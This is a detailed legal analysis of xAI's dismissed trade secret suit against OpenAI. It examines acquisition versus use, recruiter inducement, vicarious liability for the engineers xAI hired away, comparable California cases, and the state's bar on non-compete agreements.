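Lawyers sometimes read *Silvaco* too broadly. Tishler, for example, says the court held that possessing a trade secret without using it isn't misappropriation. But Intel never possessed the source code, so the court didn't have to decide what would follow if it had, and Rushing expressly left "the outer limits of acquisition" open. His remark about passive receipt is dictum, which may persuade other courts but doesn't bind them. The case was also decided under the California Uniform Trade Secrets Act (CUTSA), so a federal judge applying the DTSA doesn't have to follow it. In practice this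 probably matters little, because the two statutes define misappropriation in very similar terms, and Koh treated the basic elements of a claim as the same under both.

### Must the company have used the secret?

A company that knowingly acquires a stolen trade secret is liable even if it never uses the secret. The federal statute lists acquisition and use as alternative forms of misappropriation, and a California court acknowledged in *Silvaco* that improper acquisition can be misappropriation without any use.

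Knowing receipt of xAI's trade secrets would have been enough for a claim against OpenAI, even without use. Many summaries of the ruling get this wrong. Beck Reed Riden's *Sarah Tishler quoted in Ars Technica article about xAI v OpenAI lawsuit* reproduces Tishler's comment to a reporter that xAI had to show OpenAI "actually received and used the alleged trade secrets", which is too strict. Tishler's own article, published about a week later, correctly says that a plaintiff needs "actual acquisition, disclosure, or use by the defendant." Lin had also treated these as alternatives in her January notice, as quoted by Law360, when she asked whether OpenAI had "directly acquired, disclosed, or used" xAI's secrets.

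A company can be liable for acquiring a trade secret it never uses, but most of the money an owner can recover is for use. Under the statute's text on govinfo, an owner can recover its actual losses and whatever the defendant unjustly gained, and a company that never opened the file may have caused little loss and gained nothing. A court can instead award a reasonable royalty, roughly what a licence would have cost, but only for unauthorised disclosure or use. Against a company that only acquired a secret, the most valuable remedy may be a court order to protect it, for example by returning the file and deleting every copy.

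Use also matters more when the plaintiff can't show that anyone but the employee ever had the secret. Lin explained in the January notice, in a passage that Mealey's reproduces, that the new employer in that situation isn't liable for the employee's theft unless it later used the secrets or the employee used them after he started work there. This rule covers a company's liability for its employee's wrong, and it doesn't require use when the company itself knowingly took the secret.

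The difference could have helped xAI. One email showing that a manager at OpenAI had knowingly accepted xAI's source code would have been enough, even if xAI never found the code inside ChatGPT.

### An engineer copies a file

Suppose an engineer copies a file of unpublished training code from her work laptop to her own and joins a competitor a week later. The code is a trade secret, and she has promised in writing to keep it confidential and not to take copies. Her old employer very probably has a claim against her, but whether it also has one against her new company depends on facts beyond the copying itself.

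If the new company's recruiter asked the engineer to bring the file and she sent it, the company is liable as soon as it receives the file, even if nobody opens it. The recruiter used improper means by inducing her to break her duty of secrecy, and the company knew this when it acquired the code. Since recruiting was the recruiter's job, the company would also struggle to argue that the recruiter made the request independently. If the engineer copied the file but never sent it, her old employer would have to argue instead that she was acting as the new company's agent.

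The wording of a company's request to a recruit matters a great deal. A company that tells a candidate to bring the training code is asking for a secret, but one that asks about a project she's proud of is not, even though she might carelessly reveal a secret in her answer. When Lin dismissed xAI's case for good in June 2026, she found that asking recruits about their past work wasn't the same as encouraging them to steal, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*. Offering generous pay isn't a request for secrets either. In *Arthur J. Gallagher v. Tarantino* (2020), which OpenAI cited, the plaintiff said a competitor's pay structure gave departing employees an incentive to take secrets, but the court replied that they could well have taken them without the competitor knowing.

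Now suppose the engineer emails the file to her new manager without being asked. The old employer's name is at the top, with the words "Internal Only". As in *Genentech*, the label gives the manager reason to know that the file contains someone else's secret and that she probably had no right to send it. But the label doesn't make receiving the email misappropriation. If he reports it to the company's lawyers and nobody keeps or uses the code, the company has a good defence under the reasoning in *Silvaco*. If he saves it to the team's shared folder, the company has arguably acquired it. If he has the team build on it, the company is using it, and the old employer has about as strong a case as it could have.

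Without the label, the manager may have no way of knowing that the code was stolen. The engineer might paste it into a new file and present it as her own work. The company would then be using a stolen secret, perhaps at great profit, but it isn't liable for its own part until it has reason to know. A letter from the old employer identifying the code could give it that reason. So could the work itself, if a reasonable manager would have asked how one person wrote a year's worth of code in a weekend.

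The engineer might also keep the file to herself and consult it at work. Because nobody else at the company knows, the old employer can't show that the company knowingly acquired or used anything through its other staff. But an employer can be vicariously liable for a wrong that its employee commits within the scope of her job, even if her manager didn't know about it and the company did nothing wrong itself. The same is true if she passes the code off as her own.

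If the engineer just keeps the file on her laptop at home, neither route makes her new company liable. She has the secret and may have broken her promise by copying it, but the company has only hired her, and she has done nothing with the file in her new job. Her old employer can sue her and ask a court to make her give the file back, but it can sue the company only if the company asked for the file or received it, or if she used it at work.

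## Why did the allegations not show that OpenAI obtained the secrets or encouraged their theft?

To make OpenAI liable for its own conduct, xAI had to allege facts showing that OpenAI obtained or used the secrets, or encouraged Li and Fraiture to take them. Lin found in February that xAI had done neither. Bloomberg Law quotes her as writing that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI". Taken literally, this is slightly too strong, since xAI had accused OpenAI of nearly everything the statute forbids. But most of those accusations only repeated the statute's wording, and judges disregard such accusations. The remaining facts concerned a recruiter, a job interview and some job offers.

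### Where the source code went

xAI alleged that both engineers copied source code to their own accounts or devices. But as OpenAI stressed in its motion, xAI never alleged that either man then transferred the code to OpenAI. xAI claimed in a heading of its original complaint that OpenAI had poached Li to get the source code, but the paragraphs under that heading didn't describe Li handing it over. Tishler points out that xAI also didn't allege that OpenAI had built any of xAI's secrets into its own systems.

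The code probably came closest to OpenAI through ChatGPT, which Li had connected to his cloud account. Even if ChatGPT read some of the files, OpenAI's position would resemble that of an email company whose customer sends a stolen attachment. The company's machines process the file, but no employee has asked for it or knows what it is. xAI would have had a much stronger claim if it had alleged that someone at OpenAI went looking through Li's files.

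### What OpenAI knew about the presentation

xAI did allege that secrets reached OpenAI in Li's interview presentation. Lin assumed that he gave it, and the claim failed because of what xAI hadn't alleged about OpenAI's knowledge. She repeated this part of her February order in the June order from the US District Court for the Northern District of California. xAI had alleged no facts suggesting that OpenAI knew the information was a trade secret, that Li had acquired it improperly, or that he was disclosing it improperly or by mistake.

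xAI didn't have to establish all of that, because improper acquisition and improper disclosure are alternatives. The alleged copying came twelve days after the presentation, so Li was presumably talking about things he had learned legitimately in his job. That left xAI to argue that he was breaking his promise of secrecy, which was a reasonable argument to make.

xAI had a harder time showing that OpenAI had reason to recognise a trade secret. An engineer can talk about a project for an hour without revealing one if he keeps to published results and techniques that everyone in the field uses, and the complaint did not rule that out. xAI's next complaint described the engineer's slides in some detail, but in June Judge Lin still found the description too vague.

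### The argument for inducement

Tishler describes inducement as xAI's primary theory. Inducement would have established knowledge, since a recruiter who asks for stolen code knows that it is stolen.

xAI alleged that two of its engineers copied its source code six days apart, when both were leaving for OpenAI and talking to the same recruiter on an encrypted app. The recruiter messaged one of them, Li, about a link the day before his upload, and a few hours after one of his downloads she sent him what xAI took for an excited reply. xAI also alleged that OpenAI made Li wait for an offer until he had the code, and that it offered both men a lot of money. It's reasonable to wonder whether the recruiter was involved when two engineers in touch with her take source code within a week, even though an engineer who does so may well be acting alone.

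xAI concluded in its original complaint, on information and belief, that OpenAI had "directed, instructed, financially rewarded, and/or otherwise encouraged" the thefts. The "and/or" shows how little xAI knew. An order, a hint and a promise of money are quite different things to do, and xAI couldn't say which of them had happened.

In a passage that Daily Journal quotes, Lin accepted that several employees had taken confidential information at around the same time, before leaving for OpenAI, and that two of them had been in touch with the same recruiter over an encrypted app. "Without more, though," she wrote, this was "insufficient to support a plausible inference that OpenAI encouraged the alleged theft."

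xAI needed to show that the engineers took the code, that they were in contact with the recruiter, and that she or someone else at OpenAI encouraged them to take it. Lin assumed that they took it, but wrote that there was "no indication that OpenAI told or encouraged them to do so". OpenAI admitted that the recruiter was in contact with both engineers, but xAI had no message in which she asked for a file, no account of a call in which she hinted at one, and no sign that either job depended on delivering anything.

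The timing of the copying is weak evidence that OpenAI encouraged it, because the timing would probably have been the same without encouragement. An engineer who decides by himself to take code to his next job will usually copy it shortly before he leaves, which is also when he is talking to a recruiter. The shared recruiter is weak evidence too, since two engineers with similar skills who are moving to the same company will often deal with the same person there.

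The timing is more suspicious in Li's case, because by OpenAI's own dates his offer came after the upload. But recruiters routinely send candidates links, so Lin had to ask whether xAI had alleged anything that distinguished the link Li received from an ordinary recruiting link. She could answer that without accepting OpenAI's explanation. OpenAI pointed out that xAI hadn't even alleged that Li could upload files to the link.

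That leaves the recruiter's "nw!" message, whose significance depends on what Li had just told her. If he had said that he had the code, her reply would be very damaging to OpenAI on either side's reading of it, but if he had said that he was running late for a call, it would mean nothing. In her January notice for the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Lin declined to guess what Li had said, calling it "an unknown statement".

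### Alliant and the insurance brokers

In October 2025, OpenAI cited two 2020 decisions by judges of Lin's court to support its argument against xAI's original complaint. In both cases, the plaintiff had facts that xAI lacked, but the court still dismissed, at least at first, the claim against the company accused of encouraging or joining in the theft.

Chen (2020), in *Arthur J. Gallagher & Co. v. Tarantino*, ruled on a dispute between two insurance brokers. Gallagher alleged that its competitor Alliant had planned since 2019 to lure staff from two of its California offices, starting with two senior employees, Don Tarantino and Michael Machette. Each left with a less senior colleague. Gallagher alleged that "Alliant and/or Mr. Tarantino" directed Tarantino's colleague to steal confidential information, and that she emailed hundreds of documents to her personal account in the months before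 she resigned, including client lists and strategies for keeping clients. In late June 2020, Tarantino took two of Gallagher's clients to golf and dinner. He and his colleague resigned in July, and within days both clients had moved to Alliant. Gallagher said that by early August it had lost nearly fifty clients and fifteen employees to Alliant. It also pointed to two earlier lawsuits in which other brokers won temporary court orders against Alliant over similar conduct.

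Chen let the trade secret claims against the four former employees go ahead. The two junior ones had offered an innocent explanation for the emails, saying they were working from home at the start of the pandemic and needed the documents for their jobs. Chen thought the timing counted against them, as did the fact that the emails concerned clients who left soon afterwards. He relied on *Starr v. Baca* (2011), a Ninth Circuit decision. Under *Starr*, a judge who finds the defendant's explanation plausible may dismiss the complaint only if that explanation is so convincing that it makes the plaintiff's implausible.

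Chen also found it plausible that Tarantino had told his colleague to take information, even though Gallagher had no message in which he did so. It was enough that the two had worked together at Tarantino's old firm and had joined and left Gallagher together, and that he had entertained a client whose information she had emailed to herself.

Alliant fared better. OpenAI's motion quotes Chen as finding "no specific facts" to support the claim that Alliant had given such a directive. He reasoned that the employees could have acted without Alliant's knowledge, even if it benefited from what they took. Alliant's pay structure didn't change his mind, because the incentives looked like ones a company might well offer for ordinary business reasons.

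OpenAI was right to rely on *Tarantino*, which is very close to xAI's case on whether a hiring company encouraged the theft. If anything, Gallagher, the plaintiff there, had stronger facts, because its clients had followed the stolen information to the new employer and nothing comparable had happened to xAI.

But the ruling on Tarantino himself could have helped xAI, because it shows that a plaintiff can get past a motion to dismiss without a written order if circumstantial facts connect the person who supposedly gave the instruction to the stolen material. Tarantino took a client to dinner while his colleague was collecting that client's information, which makes more sense if he knew what she was doing. xAI alleged nothing like that about the recruiter. Everything it described her doing, apart perhaps from "nw!", makes just as much sense if she had never heard of the source code. She also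 had no long history with either engineer that would make them likely to steal at her request.

### CleanFish and the mussel farm

The second decision was *CleanFish, LLC v. Sims*, which the US District Court for the Northern District of California issued in March 2020. Dale Sims had co-founded CleanFish, a seafood wholesaler, and stayed on as an employee after selling it in 2018. In May 2019 he set up a competing company and resigned two weeks later. CleanFish accused him of working with Island Sea Farms, a Canadian mussel supplier, to take its customer data.

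The supplier's behaviour looked suspicious. CleanFish alleged that the supplier had been in continuous contact with Sims while he still worked for CleanFish. On the day Sims resigned, the supplier told CleanFish that it would no longer sell the company mussels. The next day, one of the supplier's employees texted Sims to ask for his customer list. A longtime customer later produced an invoice showing that the supplier had filled an order the customer had placed with CleanFish.

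The court dismissed the trade secret claims but let CleanFish try again. It found no facts showing that the supplier knew that the information from Sims belonged to CleanFish, that it was legally protected, or that he had obtained it wrongfully. The supplier's constant contact with Sims didn't show this. The court required facts that "tend to exclude" an innocent explanation, reasoning that companies can misuse trade secret claims to hold back competitors.

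The text message is the kind of fact xAI was missing, because in it an employee of the accused company asked for a customer list. The request was ambiguous, though. By then Sims had his own company, so "his" list could have been a list of its customers. The employee said in a sworn statement that she only wanted to know whose details to put on the packing slips for his orders. The court discussed her explanation when it decided whether it had jurisdiction over her, and its ruling on the trade secret claims didn't depend on it.

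*CleanFish* helps OpenAI, but less than *Tarantino* does. The accused company in *CleanFish* was a supplier, not a new employer, so the court wasn't considering what a recruiter might say to a candidate. The court also had a separate reason to dismiss the claims, because CleanFish had described its secrets so broadly, as customer lists and sales figures, that they could have belonged to any business. It is also easier to make an innocent mistake about who owns a list of seafood buyers than about who owns Grok's source code. If the recruiter had texted Li to ask for "his source code" while Li was working at xAI, OpenAI would have struggled to find an innocent explanation.

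The second attempt also went badly for CleanFish. In August, Huffman (2020) reported in *Judge dismisses most of trade secret suit against CleanFish co-founder* that the judge had dismissed most of the case. Sims told him, "I didn't do any of the things they said I'd done".

### Do the facts point further together?

At the hearing, xAI's lawyers asked Lin to consider their allegations together and said that the "whole gestalt" was enough (Atkins, 2026, *XAI Fights Uphill To Keep Alive OpenAI IP Theft Suit*). *Judge signals skepticism toward xAI trade secrets suit against OpenAI* (Daily Journal, 2026) describes them as arguing that they could show a "loose pattern".

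They were right that facts can be stronger together. One departing employee with a stolen file shows almost nothing about his new employer, but if twenty people leave for that employer and each takes a different piece of the same program, somebody has probably coordinated them. Lin didn't reject this reasoning. According to Courthouse News Service, she found the facts insufficient both individually and collectively, and she considered the main ones together in the passage about the encrypted app.

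The facts xAI alleged weren't very independent of one another. The timing, the contact with a recruiter and the job offers all come with changing jobs, so alleging all three adds much less than it seems to. The allegations about the other six employees add little evidence of a pattern, because xAI didn't accuse any of them of copying source code or connect anything they did to a request from the recruiter. If OpenAI had been using its recruits to collect xAI's code, one might expect more than two of the eight to have taken some.

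Lin could have inferred more from a comparison between people who left xAI for OpenAI and people who left for other places, as OpenAI pointed out some were doing at the time. If xAI could have alleged that the others took nothing while OpenAI's recruits kept leaving with source code, the difference would have needed an explanation. Without that comparison, it's hard to know whether the two thefts are evidence about OpenAI or about how well xAI guarded its code.

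### Should the encrypted messages have counted for more?

An employee looking for another job has an obvious reason to hide the search from his employer, and a recruiter who wants to hire him has the same reason to help. Using an encrypted app like Signal on a personal phone is a sensible way to do that whether or not anyone is stealing anything, though in some cases it would be incriminating. According to OpenAI, xAI had access to Li's email, so he would have had good reason not to discuss his plans there.

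Private messaging also seems to be common at these companies. OpenAI says that xAI has its own staff use personal messaging apps for work. In a separate Texas case, OpenAI (2026) accused xAI of destroying relevant evidence by using messages that delete themselves after a set time. It filed that accusation on 2 February, the day before its lawyers appeared before Lin. The accusation comes from an opponent, so it may be wrong. It's also a little awkward for OpenAI, which wanted the Texas court to hold missing messages against the company that sent them. But the two positions are compatible, because OpenAI argued in Texas that xAI had a legal duty to preserve the messages, while the question before Lin was whether choosing a private app suggests that people were discussing a theft on it.

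xAI's better argument is that encryption explains why it had so little to allege. A recruiter who wanted stolen code would have good reason not to ask for it by email, so a rule that requires the plaintiff to describe the request would protect companies that are careful about where they make it. The Supreme Court's decision in *Twombly* gives this argument some support. It requires enough facts to "raise a reasonable expectation that discovery will reveal evidence" of wrongdoing, a phrase that OpenAI quoted in its motion. Some judges might expect to find such evidence in the recruiter's messages, because she was in contact with both engineers who allegedly stole source code within a week.

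A judge who started from *Starr*, as Chen did, might have let the part of the claim about Li continue. In June Lin relied instead on the stricter Ninth Circuit rule, which requires facts that tend to rule out the innocent explanation. Chen's opinion includes both rules without fully reconciling them. They conflict less than they appear to, because *Starr* only helps a plaintiff whose explanation is already plausible, and Lin found that xAI's wasn't. But that finding depends on a judge's sense of how recruiters and departing engineers normally behave, and another judge might have seen Li's last week at xAI differently.

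Lin's answer still seems better, mainly because xAI knew an unusual amount for a plaintiff that hadn't had discovery from OpenAI. It had already sued Li, and it said he had admitted the theft. It also had at least some of the recruiter's messages to him, since it described two of them. If Li had told xAI that the recruiter asked for the code, or if any message it held had hinted at such a request, xAI would surely have said so in the complaint.

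## Why was OpenAI not liable for the acts of the people it hired?

OpenAI was not liable for what its recruits did because xAI alleged no facts showing that any of them misused its secrets in their work for OpenAI. The two engineers who allegedly copied source code, Li and Fraiture, did so while they still worked for xAI, and Li never joined OpenAI. According to Daily Journal, Lin rejected xAI's vicarious liability claim in February because the alleged misappropriation came before OpenAI employed the recruits and xAI had nothing to show that they used the secrets afterwards.

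### How vicarious liability works

If a driver carelessly hits a cyclist while making deliveries for a company, the cyclist can sue the company, even if it trained the driver well and told him to slow down. The usual justification is that a company that profits from its employees' work should pay for the harm they do in the course of it. Lawyers often call this rule *respondeat superior*, Latin for "let the master answer".

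This rule could have solved xAI's biggest problem, because xAI would not have had to rely on the recruiter or the interview. It would have been enough for one engineer to open xAI's code at his desk at OpenAI to help him finish a project, even if he hid this from everyone he worked with.

A trade secret owner who sues a new employer on this basis needs to allege facts showing that:

1. the person was working for the company when he committed the wrong;
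2. he was acting within the scope of his job, and at least partly to benefit the company;
3. what he did was misappropriation.

In the January notice from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Lin took the rule from *Flexport v. Freightmate AI*, which she had decided in July 2025. The rule is that a new employer isn't liable for an employee's theft of trade secrets before starting the job if the secrets are not later used, even if the employee meant to benefit that employer.

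Lin added that an employee can be acting within the scope of his job even when he does something his employer has forbidden. OpenAI's policy of telling recruits not to bring other companies' information is some evidence that it didn't encourage theft, but OpenAI could still have been liable if an engineer had broken the policy to get his work done faster. It would probably not have been liable if he had used xAI's code only for his own weekend business.

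### Li and Fraiture

The argument for liability fails at the first step for Li because, as Lin noted in January, Li never worked at OpenAI. Whatever he did in July 2025, he didn't do it as OpenAI's employee, and he never had a job there in which to use the code later.

Fraiture's case is harder because he did take the job. xAI alleged that he copied the source code one day after accepting OpenAI's offer and about a month before starting. He still worked for xAI then, so OpenAI wasn't vicariously liable for the copying itself. To make OpenAI vicariously liable, xAI had to allege that he used the code, or the recording of Musk, after he started there.

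Fraiture copied xAI's source code in July, the day after accepting a similar job at OpenAI, which suggests he thought it might be useful there. But his intentions may have changed before he started. xAI sued Li on 28 August and obtained a court order against him on 2 September, Fraiture's first day at OpenAI. By then Fraiture had an excellent reason not to use any xAI files he still had.

OpenAI's *Notice of Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike Allegations* (2025) relied on xAI's statement that Fraiture had deleted the code before he started at OpenAI. The motion answered xAI's original complaint, and Lin didn't mention any deletion when she discussed Fraiture in January. Her reasoning would apply even if he had kept the code on his laptop at home throughout his time at OpenAI.

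xAI couldn't fill the gap by pointing out how similar his two jobs were. In some states a court may infer that a person in such a position will inevitably end up using his old employer's secrets, but California rejects this idea, known as inevitable disclosure. Tishler cites *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), in which a California appeal court reasoned that the doctrine would turn an ordinary employment agreement into a promise not to work for a competitor, contrary to the state's strong policy against such promises. xAI was suing under a federal statute, but Tishler says that federal courts in the Ninth Circuit consistently take the same approach when they decide whether a complaint is good enough.

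xAI might have done better elsewhere. In a 2017 Illinois case, a motor company had hired a competitor's employee who allegedly saved dozens of trade secrets to a thumb drive before leaving. The company argued that the competitor hadn't specifically alleged any disclosure or use, and the court rejected the argument, according to Fisher Phillips' *Don't "Hire" a Lawsuit*.

### The other six

The finance executive did go to work at OpenAI, in a data centre role, so he might have had a chance to use what he knew. But xAI's evidence that he used it was his hostile reply when xAI asked him for a certification. Even if he despised xAI and didn't care about its secrets, that is little evidence of what he did at OpenAI.

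Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* reproduces a summary of the First Amended Complaint that describes much stronger allegations. According to the summary, xAI accused the executive of taking a confidential data centre expansion plan to OpenAI, and accused OpenAI of building xAI's methods into its own training infrastructure. Either allegation would have been directly relevant to whether OpenAI used xAI's secrets. But Lin mentioned neither in January when she listed what xAI had alleged about each employee, and Tishler, who wrote the summary, said in March that xAI had not alleged that OpenAI incorporated any of its secrets. If the complaint did contain these allegations, Lin must have considered them mere conclusions.

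xAI accused only the two employees who kept work chats of passing on information after they left. That might have satisfied the first step if they had already started at OpenAI by then, but xAI failed at the other two. It didn't allege facts showing that the chats contained trade secrets. And because it didn't say who received the information, Lin couldn't infer that sharing it was part of anyone's job or benefited OpenAI.

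Two more employees simply changed jobs. They had allegedly done nothing for which anyone could be liable.

The remaining employee tried to open an internal xAI document after he had joined OpenAI. Because he already worked there, the timing didn't rule out OpenAI's liability, and if his new job involved data centres, reading a document about them might well have been within its scope. But he couldn't open the document, so there was no misappropriation. The federal criminal law on trade secret theft punishes attempts, but the civil definition of misappropriation doesn't include them.

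xAI could still have argued that the attempt was evidence of something else, such as a habit among its former staff of looking for its information on OpenAI's behalf. One failed attempt is weak evidence of that. He may have clicked on an old link, and the attempt suggests, if anything, that he had no copy of his own. xAI also presumably learned of it from its own access records. If so, it could probably have found any successful attempts as well.

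### The court order against Li

xAI's separate suit against Li was going on at the same time as a criminal investigation. According to Li's court filings, as Beck Reed Riden describes them, FBI agents searched his home, his car, his hotel room and Li himself on the day before xAI sued him. They took three phones, several computers, notebooks and a flash drive, among other things. The authorities formally told him that he was the subject of a federal criminal investigation. That isn't a charge, but a conviction for trade secret theft can bring up to ten years in prison on each count.

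On 2 September 2025 xAI obtained a temporary restraining order against Li, an emergency order that keeps things as they are until a judge can hold a fuller hearing. It required Li to hand over his devices and accounts and to identify every place where xAI's information might be stored. It also barred him from taking any role at OpenAI until xAI had confirmed that all its confidential information in his possession had been deleted.

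Li's lawyers objected that he couldn't comply without admitting that he had possessed and moved the data, and that prosecutors could use this admission against him. He invoked the Fifth Amendment, the constitutional right not to incriminate oneself, in response to many of xAI's questions and demands for documents. On 9 September Lin, who was also the judge in that case, ruled that Li had to appear for questioning under oath but could claim the privilege one question at a time. She scheduled a hearing for 2 December on a preliminary injunction, an order that would last longer. The investigation was still open in February 2026, according to Belanger's report on the dismissal of the OpenAI case.

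Lin also let xAI immediately start seeking evidence from third parties in the Li case. OpenAI was not a party to that case, so xAI may have been able to ask it for documents about Li long before the suit against OpenAI could reach discovery.

OpenAI withdrew Li's job offer after the restraining order, so he never worked there. Tishler points out that the order hurt xAI's case against OpenAI, because xAI couldn't argue that OpenAI, through Li, had used anything he took.

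She is right about the effect, but the order probably cost xAI very little. If Li had started work, xAI would still have needed facts showing that he used the code there, and it had no such facts about Fraiture, who did start. The order may not even have been the only thing keeping Li out. xAI alleged that he was due to begin on 19 August, two weeks before the order, so if that date is right, something else had already delayed him. And the order did what xAI wanted. A company that succeeds in stopping anyone from using its secrets can hardly complain that it has lost a claim over their use. (The order also didn't affect the claim that OpenAI itself had obtained the code from Li in July, which failed for other reasons.)

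Tishler earlier suggested that a conviction or guilty plea could transform the case against OpenAI, since it would largely establish that someone had stolen xAI's secrets. That would matter at a trial, but it wouldn't have changed the result in February, because Lin was already assuming that Li had taken the code.

### Alert Enterprise, Apple and Flexport

In January, Lin explained why the allegations about Fraiture were insufficient, citing *Alert Enterprise, Inc. v. Rana*, a 2023 decision by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Alert had sued a former employee and his new company, SoloInsight. The claims against the employee were on hold for arbitration, so the court considered only the claims against the company, as Lin did in xAI's case.

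OpenAI also relied on Davila (2023), a ruling in *Apple Inc. v. Rivos, Inc. et al*, where Apple had sued Rivos and seven individuals. Of these rulings, only Lin's own in *Flexport* reached the opposite result. Flexport, a logistics company, sued Freightmate AI and two former employees who had allegedly taken its files to build a competing product.

| New company | What its people allegedly took | What pointed to use at the new company | Trade secret claim against the company |
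|---|---|---|---|
| SoloInsight | Thousands of files, after which the employee erased the evidence | Nothing specific | Failed |
| Rivos | Apple's confidential information | An employee still had some of it | Failed |
| Freightmate AI | Source code and other confidential files | A product that worked like the stolen code, and very fast growth | Survived |
| OpenAI, for Fraiture | Source code and a recording of Musk | A similar job | Failed |

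The facts in Alert's case look worse for the new employer than those in xAI's. By OpenAI's account of the case, Alert alleged that its employee had conspired with SoloInsight to steal its secrets and had returned none of its files before he started there. SoloInsight said the files weren't on its systems but refused to confirm that it had screened or investigated him. The court still found nothing to support an inference that he took, used or disclosed Alert's secrets after becoming SoloInsight's employee.

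*Apple* covers the case where a recruit keeps what he took. In a passage OpenAI quotes, Davila wrote that an employee's "mere possession" of Apple's information didn't support an inference that he had disclosed or used it in his job at Rivos. So it would have made little difference if Fraiture had kept the source code. Davila let part of Apple's case continue, though, so OpenAI couldn't cite the ruling as a complete defense victory.

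Flexport's claim against Freightmate was also in doubt at first. *Judge casts doubt on Flexport's US trade secrets claim against AI rival* (Dinzeo, 2025) reports that at the June 2025 hearing, Lin asked Flexport to explain how shipping documents that someone had fed into ChatGPT could be a trade secret. She also said the company might need to explain more clearly how anyone had misused its data. Five weeks later, she let the claim proceed.

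OpenAI attributes the different outcome to several allegations that Flexport made and xAI didn't. Flexport alleged that its former employee had kept the secrets and that Freightmate still had them. Flexport also alleged that he and Freightmate "used, and continue[d] to use" them to launch products and build partnerships at an "incredible" speed. And Freightmate had released a product whose functions resembled those of the allegedly stolen source code.

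Some of these allegations are more useful than others. "Used, and continue to use" is close to the kind of conclusion that OpenAI urged Lin to disregard in xAI's complaint, and nearly any plaintiff could write it. The allegation that the defendants still had the files was stronger. FreightWaves' *Flexport lawsuit accuses Freightmate AI of copyright infringement* quotes a response that the files "were inadvertently retained and not accessed or used by Freightmate." But after *Apple*, keeping the files isn't enough. The product, which anyone could look at, made it plausible to Lin that the defendants had used the code and not just kept it.

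Freightmate denied this. Its lawyers told the court that none of the work leading to its product took place while its founders were employed at Flexport, according to Revill, in *Freightmate AI seeks dismissal of Flexport copyright lawsuit*. That is a poor answer to vicarious liability, which depends on what the founders did after they left, though it would be a good answer to a claim that they had built the product on Flexport's time.

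Flexport also had an easier case to make against Freightmate. The people accused of taking Flexport's files had founded Freightmate, so almost anything they did with Flexport's code would have been done for the new company. Freightmate had only come out of stealth mode in June 2024, and a new company's product is fairly easy to compare with what its founders allegedly took. But OpenAI already had a leading language model before any of the eight left xAI, so if ChatGPT had improved in the autumn of 2025, nobody outside the company could have said whether Fraiture had anything to do with it.

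### Does the rule reward employers who don't ask?

According to Courthouse News Service, Lin warned in the February order that if she accepted xAI's argument, companies would risk liability whenever they hired someone who had improperly taken files from a previous job, even without a claim that anyone had used them. In January she had called this "a hair's breadth away from imposing liability based on mere possession."

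Judge Lin was describing a company that didn't know about the taking beforehand and didn't ratify it afterwards by learning of it and adopting it as its own act. Such a company can do little to prevent the theft. It can tell recruits not to bring anything, but it can't search their laptops while they work for someone else. If it faced a lawsuit every time a recruit ignored the warning, it might stop hiring from competitors that often sue, and engineers who had taken nothing would lose job offers.

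One can object that her rule rewards companies that avoid finding out whether their recruits took files. A company that questions its recruits closely may discover a stolen file and then have to act on it, while one that asks nothing stays ignorant and produces no awkward records. SoloInsight won even though it refused to say whether it had checked its new employee.

Vicarious liability partly answers this objection, because it doesn't depend on what the company knew. If a recruit uses stolen code at work, his employer can be liable whether or not it questioned him, so not asking is risky. Deliberate ignorance isn't a safe defence to a claim about the company's own conduct either, since having reason to know can be enough for liability.

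Use is hard to prove because the owner of the code has to allege it before it can get evidence from inside the new company, and a company that never investigates has no report for anyone to find. Lin told xAI in March that it should have investigated before suing, Bloomberg Law reports, but an outside investigation would not have shown xAI what was on Fraiture's screen. The objection is strongest in cases like this, where any use would leave no trace visible to an outsider.

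The argument has less force against OpenAI than against SoloInsight if, as OpenAI says, it asked xAI before the suit what was missing so that OpenAI could look for it. xAI also had another way to look for evidence. An owner can sue the person who took the files, have experts examine his devices, and add or sue the new employer if they find signs of use. xAI did sue Li, but he was the one recruit who could not have used anything at OpenAI. A suit against Fraiture would have been more likely to turn up the evidence xAI needed, though he too might have invoked the Fifth Amendment, or the case might have gone to private arbitration, as Alert's claims against its former employee did.

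## Could xAI sue over the recruiting itself?

xAI could not sue over the recruiting alone. A company in California can hire as many of a competitor's staff as it can persuade to come, provided it does nothing else unlawful to get them. xAI brought two state-law claims that touched on OpenAI's hiring, one for unfair competition and one for interference. Both depended on the same alleged theft as its trade secret claim.

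### California's ban on non-compete agreements

In much of the United States, an employer can ask a new engineer to sign a non-compete agreement, a promise not to work for a competitor for some time after leaving. California has refused to enforce most such promises since 1872. Section 16600 of its Business and Professions Code makes a contract void to the extent that it stops someone from practising a lawful profession, trade or business. The few exceptions are mainly for people who sell a business or leave a partnership.

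So xAI couldn't have used a contract to keep its California engineers from working for OpenAI. It could and did make them promise not to reveal its secrets, but that kind of promise doesn't restrict where a person may work.

The hiring company benefits too. In *Cypress Semiconductor v. Maxim Integrated Products* (2015), Cypress sued a competitor that had recruited its engineers, claiming that the identities of its touchscreen team were a trade secret. Those names came from one industry website and published patent records. A California appeal court called Cypress's theories "not merely specious, but nonsensical", according to IPWatchdog's *When Trade Secret Claims Become Non-Competes by Another Name* (2026).

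Hiring many people at once doesn't change this. In July 2026 Apple filed a trade secrets suit against OpenAI over the recruitment of Apple hardware staff. In Daily Journal's *Apple-OpenAI dispute puts hiring practices under trade secrets microscope* (2026), Stanford law professor Mark Lemley said that hiring many employees, or even "coaching" them on how to leave, isn't illegal in California and may be good business practice. He added that OpenAI would have a problem if the employees had taken confidential documents and OpenAI was using them.

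California employers can't restrain competition by contract, so they have a strong incentive to try trade secret law instead, and judges there are aware of this. California makes plaintiffs identify their secrets precisely. According to a ruling in *Mattel v. MGA Entertainment*, quoted by IPWatchdog, this requirement is meant to stop employers from "using trade secret law as a weapon against employee mobility".

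### Inevitable disclosure

An employer without a non-compete agreement might still argue inevitable disclosure, the theory that a former engineer will inevitably use the employer's secrets in a similar job.

The theory became famous through *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995), in which the federal appeals court in Chicago applied Illinois law. William Redmond, a senior PepsiCo manager who knew its plans for sports drinks and teas, had accepted a job at Quaker, which sold Gatorade and Snapple. PepsiCo didn't show that he had taken any documents. The court still upheld an order that kept him out of the job for about five months, because it thought he could hardly avoid relying on what he knew.

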